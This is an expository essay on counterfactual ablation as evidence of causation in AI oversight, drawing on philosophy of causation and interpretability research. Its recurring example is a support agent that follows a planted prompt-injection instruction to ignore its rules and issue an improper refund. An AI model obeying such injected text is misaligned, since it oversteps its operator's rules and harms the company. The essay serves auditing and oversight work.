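# Counterfactual ablation as evidence of causal responsibility in AI oversight

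## The removal test and its uses in AI oversight

Counterfactual ablation is a method for finding out what one part of a process contributed to its outcome. An investigator removes or replaces the part, runs the process again, and treats the change in the outcome as that part's contribution. In AI oversight, the work of checking what AI systems do and why, researchers ablate training examples, components of neural networks, sentences in prompts, and single steps taken by an AI agent (a language model that acts through software tools). From the result, they often conclude that a component is responsible for a behaviour or that a step caused a failure. Whether the result supports that conclusion depends a good deal on how the parts combine and on what replaced the missing part.

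### The four steps

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a customer-support agent that reads a message containing a planted instruction to ignore the rules and issue a full refund. The agent finds the customer's order, decides on a refund, issues it and sends a polite reply. We can add a second fault to this example, in which the agent also reads a policy note with a mistake in it, and the customer qualifies for a refund under the note as written. We will call the planted instruction A and the mistaken note B. The refund is improper, and the company wants to know what caused it.

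An investigator who suspects the message would go through four steps:

1. Record the factual run, meaning the run that actually took place: what the agent read, what it did, how it ended.
2. Alter one part, for instance by deleting the planted instruction, and leave everything before that point alone.
3. Run the agent again from there.
4. Compare the new outcome with the factual one.

Score a refund as 1 and no refund as 0. The effect of the instruction is then the factual score minus the altered score. Liu and Li (2026), in *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories*, a survey of agent methods, write the same subtraction for a run τ and a step eᵢ as

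ΔU(eᵢ) = U(τ) − U(τ[eᵢ → ∅])

where U is the score of a run and the arrow stands for swapping the step for a baseline. The record comes first because there is otherwise nothing to subtract from. An effect, writes Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, is "a contrast against something that happened".

Rerunning is the most resource-intensive step, and people sometimes skip it. *State-Centric Decision Process* (2026) estimated how much worse its agent would do without certain mechanisms by rescoring recorded runs under altered rules. This assumes the agent's later actions would have stayed the same. The paper concedes that an unchecked error could have led the agent to act differently than it did in the recorded run, in which case the true damage was probably larger than the estimate.

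A language model's output depends partly on chance, and Shah notes that hosted models vary even at the setting meant to remove randomness. A single rerun is therefore weak evidence. If the factual run ended in a refund and 3 of 20 reruns without the instruction do too, the estimated effect is 1 − 0.15 = 0.85, with a margin of error.

The removal test is appealing mostly because an AI system can be rerun. The *Integrated Inferences* textbook chapter *Causal Models* points out that a causal effect is the difference between two outcomes, and that we can normally observe at most one of them. A company can rerun its support agent with one message removed, which nobody could do with a speech from last year's election.

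### The but-for test and the causal model

The removal test follows the same rule as the but-for test in law, under which something is a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. For example, a driver's speeding is a cause of a crash if the car would otherwise have stopped in time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* describes the but-for test as by far the dominant explicit test of factual causation in Anglo-American tort and criminal law. In *Bostock v. Clayton County, Georgia* (2020), an employment discrimination case, the U.S. Supreme Court majority summarized the test as an instruction to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". The philosopher David Lewis based his 1973 theory of causation on a similar idea, that a cause makes a difference to what would otherwise have happened.

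"Would have happened" needs a precise definition, since there are many ways to imagine an event away. A structural causal model provides one through a set of variables and an equation for each, stating how it depends on the others and, where chance plays a part, on background noise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses a gas grill as an example. The flame equals the gas level times the igniter (1 if someone presses it, 0 if not), and how well the meat cooks equals the flame times the meat's position (1 if it is on the grill, 0 if not). If the gas is on high, the igniter is pressed and the meat is on the grill, the meat comes out well done.

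An intervention sets one variable to a chosen value by overriding its equation and leaves the other equations unchanged. If someone forces the flame to low while the gas knob is at high, the meat comes out rare, but the knob stays at high because the flame has no effect on it. Someone who merely observes a low flame, however, has reason to suspect that the knob is low too.

Shah treats an agent run as a model of this kind. Each action depends on the agent's full context and a random draw, each tool result depends on the action, and the final score depends on the whole run. The available interventions are redrawing an action, forcing a different one, replacing a tool's result, editing the history, and swapping in another model from some step onward.

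### One refund with two causes

Three variables are enough to model the refund. A is 1 if the planted instruction is present, B is 1 if the mistaken note is present, and R is 1 if the agent pays. The details given so far don't determine the equation for R. Either text may be enough to make the agent pay, so that R is the larger of A and B (the OR case). Or the agent may pay only when it finds both a demand and a policy that seems to allow it, so that R = A × B (the AND case). In the factual run, both texts are present and the agent pays, which is consistent with either case.

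| What the investigator removes | OR: either text suffices | AND: the refund takes both |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the factual run) | refund | refund |
| A, the planted instruction | refund, effect 0 | no refund, effect 1 |
| B, the mistaken note | refund, effect 0 | no refund, effect 1 |
| A and B together | no refund, effect 1 | no refund, effect 1 |

The OR case is an example of redundancy, in which any one of two or more parts can produce the outcome alone. An auditor who removed only one text at a time would find effects of 0 and 0 and conclude that neither text was responsible. The auditor would find the same effects if neither text mattered and the agent refunded everyone. Only removing both texts together distinguishes the two cases.

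In the AND case, the two texts are a joint cause because they produce the outcome only together. The single effects are 1 and 1, which add up to 2 for one refund. Shah calls this double-counting. The but-for test still works in this case, as long as nobody adds up the results. The U.S. Supreme Court gives the example of a collision in which one driver ran a red light and the other failed to signal a turn. Each failure is a but-for cause, and neither driver can avoid responsibility by blaming the other.

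The effect of removing A also depends on whether B is present. With B absent, removing A has an effect of 1 in the OR case and 0 in the AND case, the reverse of the table's values with B present. So the effect of the planted instruction is defined only relative to what else was present. The Shapley value is one attempt to define a single effect, by averaging a part's contribution over all the orders in which the parts could be added.

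The two cases also show that removal detects whether a part is necessary. A part is necessary if the outcome fails without it, as a fire fails without oxygen. It is sufficient if its presence brings the outcome about, as pulling the plug makes a lamp go dark. Each text is necessary but not sufficient alone in the AND case, and sufficient but not necessary in the OR case. To detect sufficiency, an investigator has to add the part to a run that lacks it.

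*Probabilities of Causation* (2013) gives both ideas a numerical form. Applied to the planted instruction, they read:

- Probability of necessity: among runs with the instruction and a refund, the chance that there would have been no refund without the instruction.
- Probability of sufficiency: among runs with no instruction and no refund, the chance that adding the instruction would have produced one.

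Suppose the mistaken note appears in a quarter of the agent's runs, independently of any planted instruction. In the OR case, the instruction's probability of necessity is 3/4, because the note alone would have produced the refund in the other quarter of runs, and its probability of sufficiency is 1. In the AND case, its probability of necessity is 1, but its probability of sufficiency is only 1/4, because the instruction produces the refund only when the note is also present.

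A company could not in general calculate these figures from its logs. *Probabilities of Causation* points out that frequencies alone do not determine them, even when no hidden common cause distorts the data. *Intervention and Conditioning in Causal Bayesian Networks* (2024) recounts examples from the computer scientist Judea Pearl in which even a causal Bayesian network, a causal model with probabilities in place of exact equations, yields only a range. Both the frequencies and the network lack information about what the same run would have done under different conditions.

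### Removal as replacement

Every removal in a working system is also a replacement, although the table treats removal as a clean operation. An ablated network component still has to output some number. A prompt without its third sentence is a different prompt, and an agent that skips a step does something else next. The effect of a removal is therefore always relative to what replaced the removed part.

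Contrastive theories of causation include the alternative to a cause in the causal relation itself. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022), Paul's smoking a pack a day seems to be a cause of his lung cancer when the alternative is not smoking at all, but not when the alternative is smoking two packs a day.

The measured effect of the mistaken policy note also depends on what replaces it. Suppose an agent with no policy follows the planted instruction and issues the refund, but an agent with the correct policy refuses. The note's effect is then 0 when it is replaced with a blank page, because the refund still goes through, and 1 when it is replaced with the correct note, because the agent declines. Both numbers are right, but the first bears on whether the company should have kept the note at all, and the second on whether it should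 have proofread it.

Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, use several replacements for a component's output. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) lists zero, the component's average output, its output on a different input (a form of resampling), a constant chosen to keep the model's errors as low as possible, and random noise added to the input. The paper notes that there is no reason to expect zero to be a component's resting state. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains how using zero differs from using the average. A component's output can be split into its average and its deviation from that average on the present input. Replacing the output with zero removes both parts, while replacing it with the average removes only the deviation.

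The choice of replacement value can determine whether an experiment finds any effect. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) tested whether a circuit, a set of components that together perform a task, works better on the band of inputs from which it was extracted. With resampled values, the circuits worked slightly better on that band in every model (p ≤ 0.028). With averaged values, the advantage was not statistically significant in any model. With zeros, it disappeared, and in two models it reversed. The paper concludes that the advantage came from the resampled values, not from real specialisation.

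Agreeing on one replacement rule does not ensure that analyses reach the same conclusion. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, varied seven analytic choices, including the replacement rule, while searching for the circuit behind a single task in the small language model GPT-2. A fixed procedure then turned each result into a statement of the sort EU law requires in technical documentation. Pairs of analyses gave different statements 73.2% of the time, and 70.1% of the time when the replacement rule was held fixed.

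Using a better replacement does not solve the problem of redundancy either. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports a search for backup components in GPT-2, which take over when other components fail. This is the OR case inside a network. Ranking components by the effect of ablating each one alone scored between 0.603 and 0.753 across four replacement rules. A ranking that also measured each component's effect with others already ablated scored between 0.941 and 0.974.

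For agents, Mahale rejects removing a step outright because that puts the system in a state it would never normally reach. Mahale prefers resampling, which means having the agent choose again at the same point and observing what follows. But if the agent would make the same choice every time, resampling changes nothing and the step scores zero, however much depended on it.

### What investigators remove, and what they measure

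The same subtraction appears in five areas of work on AI systems.

In interpretability, researchers remove a component and measure the change in the network's output. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) studied the 144 attention heads of GPT-2, which carry information between positions in a text. Huang zeroed the heads one at a time and measured the fall in the log-probability of the correct next word. For five heads selected using one half of the examples, the average fall on the other half was 0.412, compared with 0.029 for heads picked at random. Huang adds that zeroing creates internal values that did not occur in training, so part of such an effect may come from later layers receiving unfamiliar input.

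In data attribution, researchers remove a training example, train the model again without it, and measure the change in its predictions.

In an input edit, experimenters remove part of what the model reads and measure the change in what it writes or does. In *Bridge Evidence* (2026), they deleted one of ten retrieved documents at one step of an agent's search and replayed the run from there. The paper attributes any resulting change in the agent's behavior solely to the deleted document. That is valid only if the agent would have behaved exactly as before when replayed with the document left in. A finding of no difference may only mean that another document contained the same fact.

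In agent audits, investigators replace an action and measure whether the run still fails.

In reward design, developers replace a step with alternatives, measure the change in the expected final score, and use that change to train the agent. One method in Liu and Li's survey samples other actions at intermediate points of a run, then continues the run repeatedly from each one to estimate how well that action would have turned out.

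### Three questions

People bring three different questions to these experiments, and a single number often has to serve for all of them.

Removal directly addresses the question of what made a difference, but even here it needs care. Mahale compared two rules on a toy agent with known equations, in which a retrieval step fetches something and a later tool call usually acts on it. The first rule selects the last step at which choosing again would still change the outcome, which was the tool call in all 60 trials. The second selects the step whose own action made the largest difference, with later chance events held fixed, which was the retrieval in 52 of the 60. Mahale regards both answers as defensible. Someone who wants to repair an agent may want a third answer, because an effective fix can lie somewhere other than the earliest cause. *ReplayRCA* (2026), a benchmark for diagnosing agent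 failures, acknowledges this.

Another question is which text the agent actually acted on and how the money left the account. In the OR case, removing either text alone has an effect of 0, even though the agent issued the refund. The table would be the same whether the agent acted on both texts or obeyed the instruction and never relied on the note, leaving it as an unused backup (philosophers call this preemption).

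The but-for test does not by itself settle who should answer for the refund, because it counts so many things as causes. The refund would not have happened without the customer's original purchase, or without the company's decision to let software make payments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) gives an example in which someone's flowers die during a holiday because nobody watered them. The flowers would have lived if either the gardener or the Queen had watered them, but only the gardener is to blame, because watering them was the gardener's job.

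The removal test can also show zero effect for people who are held responsible. When two wrongdoers each do enough to cause a harm alone, removing either one's act would not prevent the harm. Anglo-American courts still hold both liable, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

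## Cases in which the removal test names the wrong causes

Courts can set the removal test aside when two wrongdoers each did enough to cause a harm. Philosophers who define causation by that test cannot do this, and for about fifty years they have been amending the definition to try to make it identify the right causes. Much of this work responds to two theories by David Lewis, from 1973 and 2000.

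### Dependence and chains

*Causation* (Lewis, 1973) starts from causal dependence between single events. An event e causally depends on a separate event c if both happened and e would not have happened without c. To work out what would have happened without c, Lewis considers the possible worlds that lack c but otherwise resemble ours most closely. In those worlds, the past normally stays as it was until just before c. For instance, if a barometer had read higher, the air pressure would have been the same and the barometer would have been wrong. An investigator who alters one step of an agent's run and leaves everything earlier alone follows much the same rule.

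Lewis held that dependence is enough for causation but not required for it. In his theory, c is a cause of e if a chain of events leads from c to e, with each event depending on the one before. He added chains partly because he believed that a cause of a cause is always a cause, whereas dependence does not always carry over in this way. He also needed them to account for preemption, in which one cause produces the effect but a backup would have produced it if the first had been absent.

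The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates preemption with two assassins who take aim at a dictator. One fires and kills him, and her partner, seeing her pull the trigger, holds his fire. If she had done nothing, her partner would have shot the dictator, so removing her act has an effect of 0. Removing her partner's act also has an effect of 0, so the removal test fails to identify her as the killer. However, a chain of dependence links only her to the death. Once her bullet is in the air, her partner has already given up his shot, so the death depends on the bullet, and the bullet depends on her taking aim.

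Philosophers call this early preemption, because the backup drops out before the effect occurs. In *Causation as Influence*, Lewis (2000) discusses an example from Harry Frankfurt in which a neuroscientist reads Jones's brain, ready to take control if Jones is about to do anything other than what she wants. Jones does what she wants unprompted, so she never steps in. If Jones's initial brain state had been different, the behaviour would still have been the same, because the neuroscientist would have taken control. Lewis concludes that Jones's brain state still caused the behaviour, and that this is enough to make Jones responsible for it.

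### Late preemption, trumping and influence

A chain of intermediate events fails to identify the cause when the backup is still under way as the effect occurs. Hall's *Two Concepts of Causation* uses the standard example, in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, and Billy's flies through the space where the bottle stood. Suzy's throw, not Billy's, caused the shattering, but removing it has an effect of 0 because Billy's rock would have hit the bottle instead. Removing her rock at any point in its flight also has an effect of 0, so no intermediate event can link her throw to the shattering.

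Suppose the agent pays the refund as soon as it reads the planted instruction, and opens the mistaken policy note only afterwards. The note would also have led it to pay, but it has already paid, so only the instruction caused the refund. If an investigator deletes the instruction, however, the agent reads the note and pays anyway. Deleting only the note doesn't prevent the refund either, so the removal test gives both an effect of 0.

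The investigator can sometimes find a step that links the instruction to the refund. Suppose the instruction also tells the agent to skip the policy check, and that blocking the payment request after the agent skips the check but before it pays would prevent the refund. The refund then depends on the request, and the request depends on the instruction. This is another case of early preemption, in which a chain of removals identifies a cause that a single removal misses.

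One proposed fix for late preemption is to describe the effect more exactly. Without Suzy's throw, the bottle would have shattered a moment later and in a slightly different way, so the exact shattering that occurred did depend on her throw. Lewis objected that too many things affect the details of an event. If a poison works more slowly on a full stomach, the exact time and manner of death depend on whether the victim ate dinner, but we would not ordinarily call dinner a cause of the death.

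For a time, Lewis preferred to compare Suzy's throw with an identical throw made while Billy was absent. The shattering does depend on that second throw. Because the two throws and flights are alike, he counted Suzy's actual throw as a cause too, and he called this quasi-dependence. He gave it up partly because of an example called trumping. A sergeant and a major both shout "Advance!" at the same moment, and the soldiers advance. They obey the senior officer, so the major's order is the cause. Removing either order alone has an effect of 0, because the soldiers would still obey the other. But the process that begins with the sergeant's shout may run uninterrupted, just as it would if the sergeant shouted alone and the soldiers obeyed. Quasi-dependence would then make the sergeant's order a cause too.

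Lewis's 2000 theory varies the cause instead of only removing it. An event c influences an event e if a substantial range of slightly different versions of c would have led to versions of e that were not all the same. One event causes another if a chain of influence runs from the first to the second. If the major had shouted "Retreat!", the soldiers would have retreated, whereas a different order from the sergeant would have changed nothing. If Suzy had aimed at the neck of the bottle, the bottle would have broken differently, but the same change to Billy's throw would have made almost no difference.

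The deletions could not show whether the planted instruction or the policy note caused the refund, but edits can. The investigator changes the instruction to ask for store credit, reruns the agent, and then tries the same edit on the note. If the agent pays before it reads the note, editing the instruction turns the refund into store credit, and editing the note has no effect.

The experiment works only if the effect can vary. Hall reports a counterexample from Stephen Yablo, in which Billy throws a Smart Rock with an onboard computer and its own propulsion, programmed to make sure that the bottle shatters exactly how and when it does. Suzy's throw is accurate, so the Smart Rock never has to correct anything. Her throw causes the shattering, but changing it would have made no difference. Collins gives a similar example in *Counterfactuals, Causation, and Preemption*, about a wizard who has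 only one spell and one time of day to cast it. An agent that can only refuse or refund in full poses the same problem.

Treating influence as causation may also count too many things as causes. Changes to the poisoned victim's dinner would change the time and manner of death, so the dinner might again count as a cause. Jonathan Schaffer has argued that influence is neither necessary nor sufficient for causation, although Noordhof, in *In defence of influence?*, considers his argument defective in important places.

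Other philosophers keep the removal test but hold some facts fixed. If we hold fixed that Billy's rock did not hit the bottle, the shattering does depend on Suzy's throw. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl built their definition of causation on this idea. Some dissenters doubt that the simple test needs repair. The dissertation *Preemption and the Counterfactual Analysis of Causation* (1999) calls the debate over how to respond to preemption premature.

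When chance is involved, a real cause can look like a hindrance. Lewis (1986), in *Postscripts to "Causation"*, imagines throwing a switch that turns off a reliable system and turns on an unreliable one. The unreliable system happens to work, so throwing the switch caused the effect even though it made the effect less likely. If the reliable system works 95% of the time and the unreliable one 60%, throwing the switch would score −0.35 in an experiment that compared success rates.

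### Double prevention and omission

In the examples so far, real causes score 0. Other events score 1 although it is doubtful that they are causes. Hall describes a wartime mission in which Suzy flies a bomber and Billy escorts her in a fighter. Billy shoots down an enemy pilot who would otherwise have shot down Suzy, and Suzy bombs her target. This is double prevention, because Billy prevents something that would have prevented the bombing. Removing Billy's shot would have prevented the bombing, so the shot scores 1. But the fight took place hundreds of miles from Suzy, who knew nothing about it, and no physical process connects it to her. Hall found in informal polling that people's judgments about the case vary quite a lot.

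Collins relays Schaffer's point that gun triggers typically work by double prevention, and nobody concludes that pulling a trigger cannot cause a gun to fire. It is therefore hard to maintain that double prevention is never causation. Skow (2023), in *Two Concepts of Double Prevention*, counts interrupting a prevention already under way as causation, but not blocking one before it has begun. On this view, pulling a trigger would be a cause, because it releases a spring that a catch is already holding back. Billy's shot would not be a cause if the enemy had not yet begun to attack Suzy.

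The removal test yields far too many causes when applied to omissions. In the example of the unwatered flowers, the gardener's failure to water them and the Queen's both score 1. Lewis accepted this result. He wrote that an absence of nerve gas is keeping us alive, and that mentioning a true cause may be inappropriate for many reasons, such as irrelevance. Baltimore (2011) calls the general problem profligate causation and develops a version that challenges the internal consistency of Lewis's metaphysics without relying on common-sense judgments about causes.

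Philosophers who want a shorter list of causes often appeal to what is normal, which rules out the Queen but not the gardener. This gives the expected answer, but it is awkward for anyone investigating blame. If the gardener's failure is a cause partly because it broke a norm, an investigator who calls it a cause has already judged what the gardener should have done. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Thomas Blanchard and Schaffer think instead that norms bias our judgments about causes without being part of causation.

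### The boulder and the hiker

Lewis's chains count any cause of a cause as a cause. In another example from Hall, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and walks on. The hiker would not have ducked without the boulder, and would not have walked on without ducking. The boulder therefore counts as a cause of the hiker walking on, which sounds absurd.

A single removal gives the sensible answer here. The hiker would have kept walking if there had been no boulder, so the boulder's effect is 0. The absurd conclusion appears only when someone combines two results that are each correct. Lewis still defended it. He thought that people resist it because they confuse what boulders generally do to hikers with what this boulder did. He also noted that historians routinely trace chains of events and treat the first event as a cause of the last.

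An example from Douglas Ehring makes that position harder to maintain. Jones puts potassium salts into a fire, the flame turns purple, and the purple flame ignites something nearby. The salts caused the purple color, but it is implausible that they caused the ignition. Cei Maslen explains this by arguing that the two links involve different contrasts. The salts made the flame purple instead of yellow, while the ignition happened because there was a flame instead of none. The encyclopedia notes that this explanation does not work for the hiker's case. Either way, an investigator who finds that one step changed a second, and that the second changed the outcome, should also test whether the first changed the outcome.

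Some repairs for preemption make this problem worse. In a case that Collins discusses, Billy plants a bomb under Suzy's desk, and Suzy notices it, takes cover and survives. If we hold the explosion fixed, her survival depends on Billy's planting the bomb, because otherwise she would not have taken cover. The same method that made Suzy's throw a cause of the shattering now makes Billy's bomb a cause of her survival. Andreas and Guenther (2022) argue that the problem is one of principle, and that the strategy sophisticated counterfactual theories use for overdetermination and preemption gives wrong results in other cases, including one of double prevention.

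### Are overdetermining factors causes?

Suppose two rocks hit a window at the same instant, and either would have shattered it. As in the OR case of the refund, removing either throw alone scores 0 and removing both scores 1. Since neither rock got there first, even a better theory would have no basis for distinguishing between the throws. Philosophers disagree about whether the two zeros are mistakes.

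Schaffer (2003) argues in *Overdetermining Causes* that each throw is a cause, partly because each plays the roles we expect of a cause. Someone who knows about only one throw can use it to predict and explain the shattering. Throwing that rock faster would have shattered the window sooner. A judge would probably reject "I didn't do it" from either vandal. Tomkow and Vihvelin, in a paper also called *Causation*, count each throw as a cause because it is a necessary part of a set of conditions sufficient for the breaking, an idea close to the NESS test in law. Adding a second thrower leaves that set of conditions in place.

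The opposing view is that only the two throws together caused the shattering. Schaffer attributes it to J. L. Mackie, Lewis and Daniel Hausman, who found the case intuitively unclear and followed their theories. If an effect must depend on its cause, the pair of throws counts as a cause but neither throw does alone. D. H. Mellor argued that a cause has to raise the probability of its effect, which neither throw can do when the other has already made the shattering certain. Schaffer replies that preemption refutes this requirement, because a weak thrower who preempts a strong one can break a window while making it less likely to break. Louis Loeb thought we need two concepts of causation, one that applies to each factor, which we use when we discuss remembering, and one that applies only to the set, which we use when we discuss killing.

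A third response is that intuition does not settle the matter. In 1973, Lewis called such cases useless for testing theories because he had no firm opinions about them, and he set them aside again in 2000. Swanson argues in *Indeterminacy in Causation* that for some pairs of events it is indeterminate whether one caused the other, and uses this idea to rethink overdetermination.

Martin Bunzl denied that overdetermination is possible. He argued that each rock affects exactly how the glass breaks, so both are necessary for the shattering that actually occurred and are joint causes of it. *What Causally Insensitive Events Tell us About Overdetermination* (2014) argues against treating every case this way, using events that are insensitive to their causes. Bunzl's argument would not help with the refund anyway if the investigator records only a 1 or a 0.

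Schaffer thinks that overdetermination is everywhere. When a big rock breaks a window, for example, either half of the rock could have broken it alone. The amount removed at a time therefore matters, because dividing a cause finely enough can make every piece score 0. If a planted message makes the same demand in five sentences, any one of which would persuade the agent, deleting any single sentence will show no effect.

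Some of these zeros are correct, however. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a bodyguard who puts an antidote into a cup of coffee, unaware that the would-be killer has decided not to poison it. The victim survives if there is an antidote or if there is no poison. This equation has the same form as the one for the two rocks, and removing the antidote has an effect of 0. That result is correct because there was no threat for the bodyguard to counter. A rule that used only the equations and counted both rock throws as causes would also count the antidote as a cause of the victim's survival.

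Schaffer's view is better for identifying who might be responsible, because treating each zero result as proof of innocence would excuse both vandals. But he infers causation partly from the fact that we would blame each of them, so an investigator cannot use that causation as independent evidence that they deserve blame.

### Dependence and production

Hall argues that the word "cause" covers two relations, dependence and production. Dependence is the but-for relation, and it can hold between omissions as well as events. Production is the relation in which one event generates another or brings it about. It is transitive and runs through a series of events that is continuous in space and time. The process itself and the laws of nature determine whether it holds, regardless of any backup nearby.

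The two relations give different answers in most of the problem cases:

| Case | What the outcome depends on | What produces the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Two rocks hit at once | neither throw alone | both throws |
| Suzy's rock arrives first | neither throw alone | Suzy's throw |
| Billy protects the bomber | Billy's shot, among other things | not Billy's shot |
| Nobody waters the flowers | the gardener's failure and the Queen's | neither failure |
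| The hiker walks on | not the boulder | not the boulder |

The idea of production handles the hiker's case especially well. The boulder produces the ducking, but the ducking only prevents a collision, so the boulder does not produce the hiker's next steps. Trumping is harder to handle. If the processes started by the two officers' shouts both run to completion, and each is just like a process that moves the soldiers on its own, the sergeant's order would seem to produce the advance along with the major's.

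Lewis objected that we often neither know nor care which relation we mean. Air brakes on a train work by double prevention and vacuum brakes by production, but a passenger who doesn't know which kind the train has can still judge that pulling the emergency cord will stop it. Hitchcock (2003), in *Of Humean Bondage*, also doubts that there is a single causal relation, but wants philosophers to describe the many ways in which events can be connected. Hall says he is much more confident of the distinction than of his own analysis of production. Kistler (2025), in *Metaphysics of Causation*, concluded that none of the main theories can fully reduce causation to something else, though some help to distinguish several useful concepts of it.

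Hall's distinction explains why people can reasonably give opposite answers about Billy's shot, but it does not determine which relation matters for a given purpose. Suzy is responsible for the broken bottle even though its breaking did not depend on her throw, and Billy deserves some credit for a bombing he did not produce. In the refund case, removal measures only dependence. To find out what produced the payment, the investigator also has to look at the record of the run, starting with what the agent had read when it paid.

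### Misses and false positives

A miss occurs when a real cause scores 0. Early preemption, late preemption and trumping lead to misses, and so does overdetermination if Schaffer is right that each factor is a cause. A miss can also occur when someone compensates for the missing part. In an example from Hall and L. A. Paul that Collins describes, Suzy and Billy push a heavy box across the floor. Billy could move it alone, but he pushes less hard because he sees Suzy using all her strength. Her push helps move the box, but it scores 0 because Billy would have pushed harder without it.

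A false positive occurs when the removal test gives a high score to a mere condition. Examples are the Queen's failure to water the flowers and, if the investigator wants to know what set off a forest fire started by lightning, the oxygen in the air. Jonathan Bennett's example is rain that delays a forest fire from January to February. Without the rain there would have been no fire in February, but Bennett denied that the rain caused the fire. Hall answers that the rain is part of the reason there was still a forest to burn. Double prevention is also a false positive if it is not causation.

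More removals can reveal a cause that the test missed, for example if the investigator removes two parts together or disables the backup first. They cannot correct a false positive in the same way, because the outcome does depend on the oxygen and on the Queen. The investigator needs a reason other than the size of the effect to exclude these two.

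## Definitions and scores for several causes at once

An investigator who tries further removals needs a rule for choosing them and combining the results. Philosophers, lawyers, computer scientists and game theorists have proposed several such rules. Some give a yes or no for each suspected cause, and others give a number. In the refund case, the rules give different results for the same facts.

### Necessary parts of a sufficient set

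*Mackie Remixed* (Strevens, 2007) describes J. L. Mackie's account, on which one event caused another if it was an insufficient but non-redundant part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition for it. Such a part is called an INUS condition, from the initials of insufficient, necessary, unnecessary and sufficient. "Necessary" here means non-redundant, so the larger condition would not be sufficient without that part, even if the outcome could occur without it. *INUS Analysis of Causation* (University of Idaho) gives a formula in which A is an INUS condition of P if P happens exactly when "(A and X) or Y" is true, and neither A nor X alone is sufficient for P.

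The planted instruction cannot produce a refund by itself, because the agent also needs an order to refund and the power to make payments. X stands for these background conditions. In the OR case, the instruction and X together are sufficient for a refund but not necessary, since the note and X would also have produced one. The instruction is non-redundant because X alone produces no refund. The instruction is therefore an INUS condition, and so is the note by the same reasoning. In the AND case, each text is also an INUS condition, with the other text included in X. Mackie's test therefore identifies both texts as causes in the OR case, whereas removing one text at a time identifies neither.

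Mackie worked in the regularity tradition, in which a cause is something that its effect regularly follows. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Regularity and Inferential Theories of Causation* (2021), that tradition lost ground after Lewis published his counterfactual theory. It did better in law, as the NESS test (for "necessary element of a sufficient set"), which H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré first described and the legal scholar Richard Wright developed. In *Causation and the Law*, Fumerton and Kress (2001) called Wright's work the most successful and influential in the area in recent years. Under the test, an event is a cause if it belongs to a set of events that all happened and are together sufficient for the outcome, but would not be sufficient without it.

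The NESS test has difficulty with preemption. In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, Halpern (2014) discusses a case in which Claire poisons Pamela's tea and Pamela drinks it, but David shoots Pamela dead before the poison can act. The poisoning and the drinking together look sufficient for death, and the drinking alone does not, so the poisoning passes the test. Wright replied that the poison would be a cause only if Pamela was still alive when it took effect. Halpern answers that adding this condition changes nothing, because anyone who drinks the tea ends up dead either way. He also asks where the list of conditions would stop, since Pamela might have been immune or received an antidote. He concludes that the test lacks a definition of "sufficient".

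Wright uses the term causal sufficiency, which requires every condition in the "if" part of a causal law to hold. *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (2020) translates this into a causal model, where the equation for an outcome contains the causal laws that apply to it. An investigator looks for necessary elements among the variables in that equation, then works backwards, repeating the search for each element found.

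This gives the right answer for the run in which the agent pays on reading the instruction and opens the mistaken note only afterwards. Let P₁ be 1 if the instruction triggers a payment and P₂ be 1 if the note does. The equations are P₁ = A, P₂ = B × (1 − P₁) and R = max(P₁, P₂), because the note can trigger a payment only if the agent has not already paid. In the factual run, P₁ is 1 and P₂ is 0. Working backwards from the refund leads to P₁ and then to the instruction, but not to the note, because the note triggered no payment. The drawback of chaining the links is that it makes the boulder a cause of the hiker's walking on, as Lewis's chains did.

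There are many other ways to make "sufficient" precise. In *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, Beckers (2021) gives six definitions of causal sufficiency and two readings of necessity, combines them into twelve definitions of causation, and argues that one of the twelve is better than the rest.

### Holding the facts of the run fixed

Halpern and Pearl kept the but-for test and changed the conditions under which an investigator applies it. They published their definition in 2001 and updated it in 2005. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, simplified it further. Under the modified definition, the fact that some variables X have the values x is an actual cause of an outcome φ if it meets three conditions:

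- **AC1:** X = x and φ both happened.
- **AC2:** There is a set W of other variables, and a different setting x′ of X, such that φ would not have happened if X had been x′ while W kept its factual values.
- **AC3:** No smaller part of X meets the first two conditions.

In symbols, AC2 reads

(M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ

where M is the causal model, u is the background conditions, w is the values that W had in the factual run, and ¬φ means that φ does not happen. AC3 excludes irrelevant additions, so that dropping a match while sneezing does not count as a cause of a fire. W can be empty, in which case AC2 is the ordinary but-for test. Every but-for cause is therefore still a cause.

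The example of Suzy and Billy's rocks shows what the set W is for. The model needs one variable for each throw, one for each rock hitting the intact bottle, and one for the shattering. Suzy's rock hits if she throws it. Billy's rock hits if he throws it and Suzy's has not already hit. To test Suzy's throw, we freeze "Billy's rock hits" at its factual value of 0 and suppose that Suzy doesn't throw. Her rock no longer hits, Billy's still doesn't because we froze that fact, and the bottle survives. Suzy's throw is therefore a cause. If we suppose instead that Billy doesn't throw, Suzy's rock shatters the bottle whichever facts we freeze, so Billy's throw is not a cause.

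An auditor can do the same with the refund. The auditor deletes the instruction and holds P₂, the payment triggered by the note, at 0, its value in the factual run. No refund goes out, so the instruction is a cause. Deleting the note does not stop the refund, whatever the auditor freezes.

The earlier versions of the definition also allowed investigators to give other variables values they never had, such as by supposing that Billy did not throw. Halpern and Pearl added a condition to stop this from making Billy's throw a cause, but it did not always work. In a counterexample by Mark Hopkins and Pearl, one guard loads a second guard's gun, the second guard never fires, and a third guard shoots the prisoner. The 2001 definition made the first guard's loading of the gun a cause of the prisoner's death, because the loading would have mattered if the second guard had fired and the third had not.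 The modified definition does not allow either supposition.

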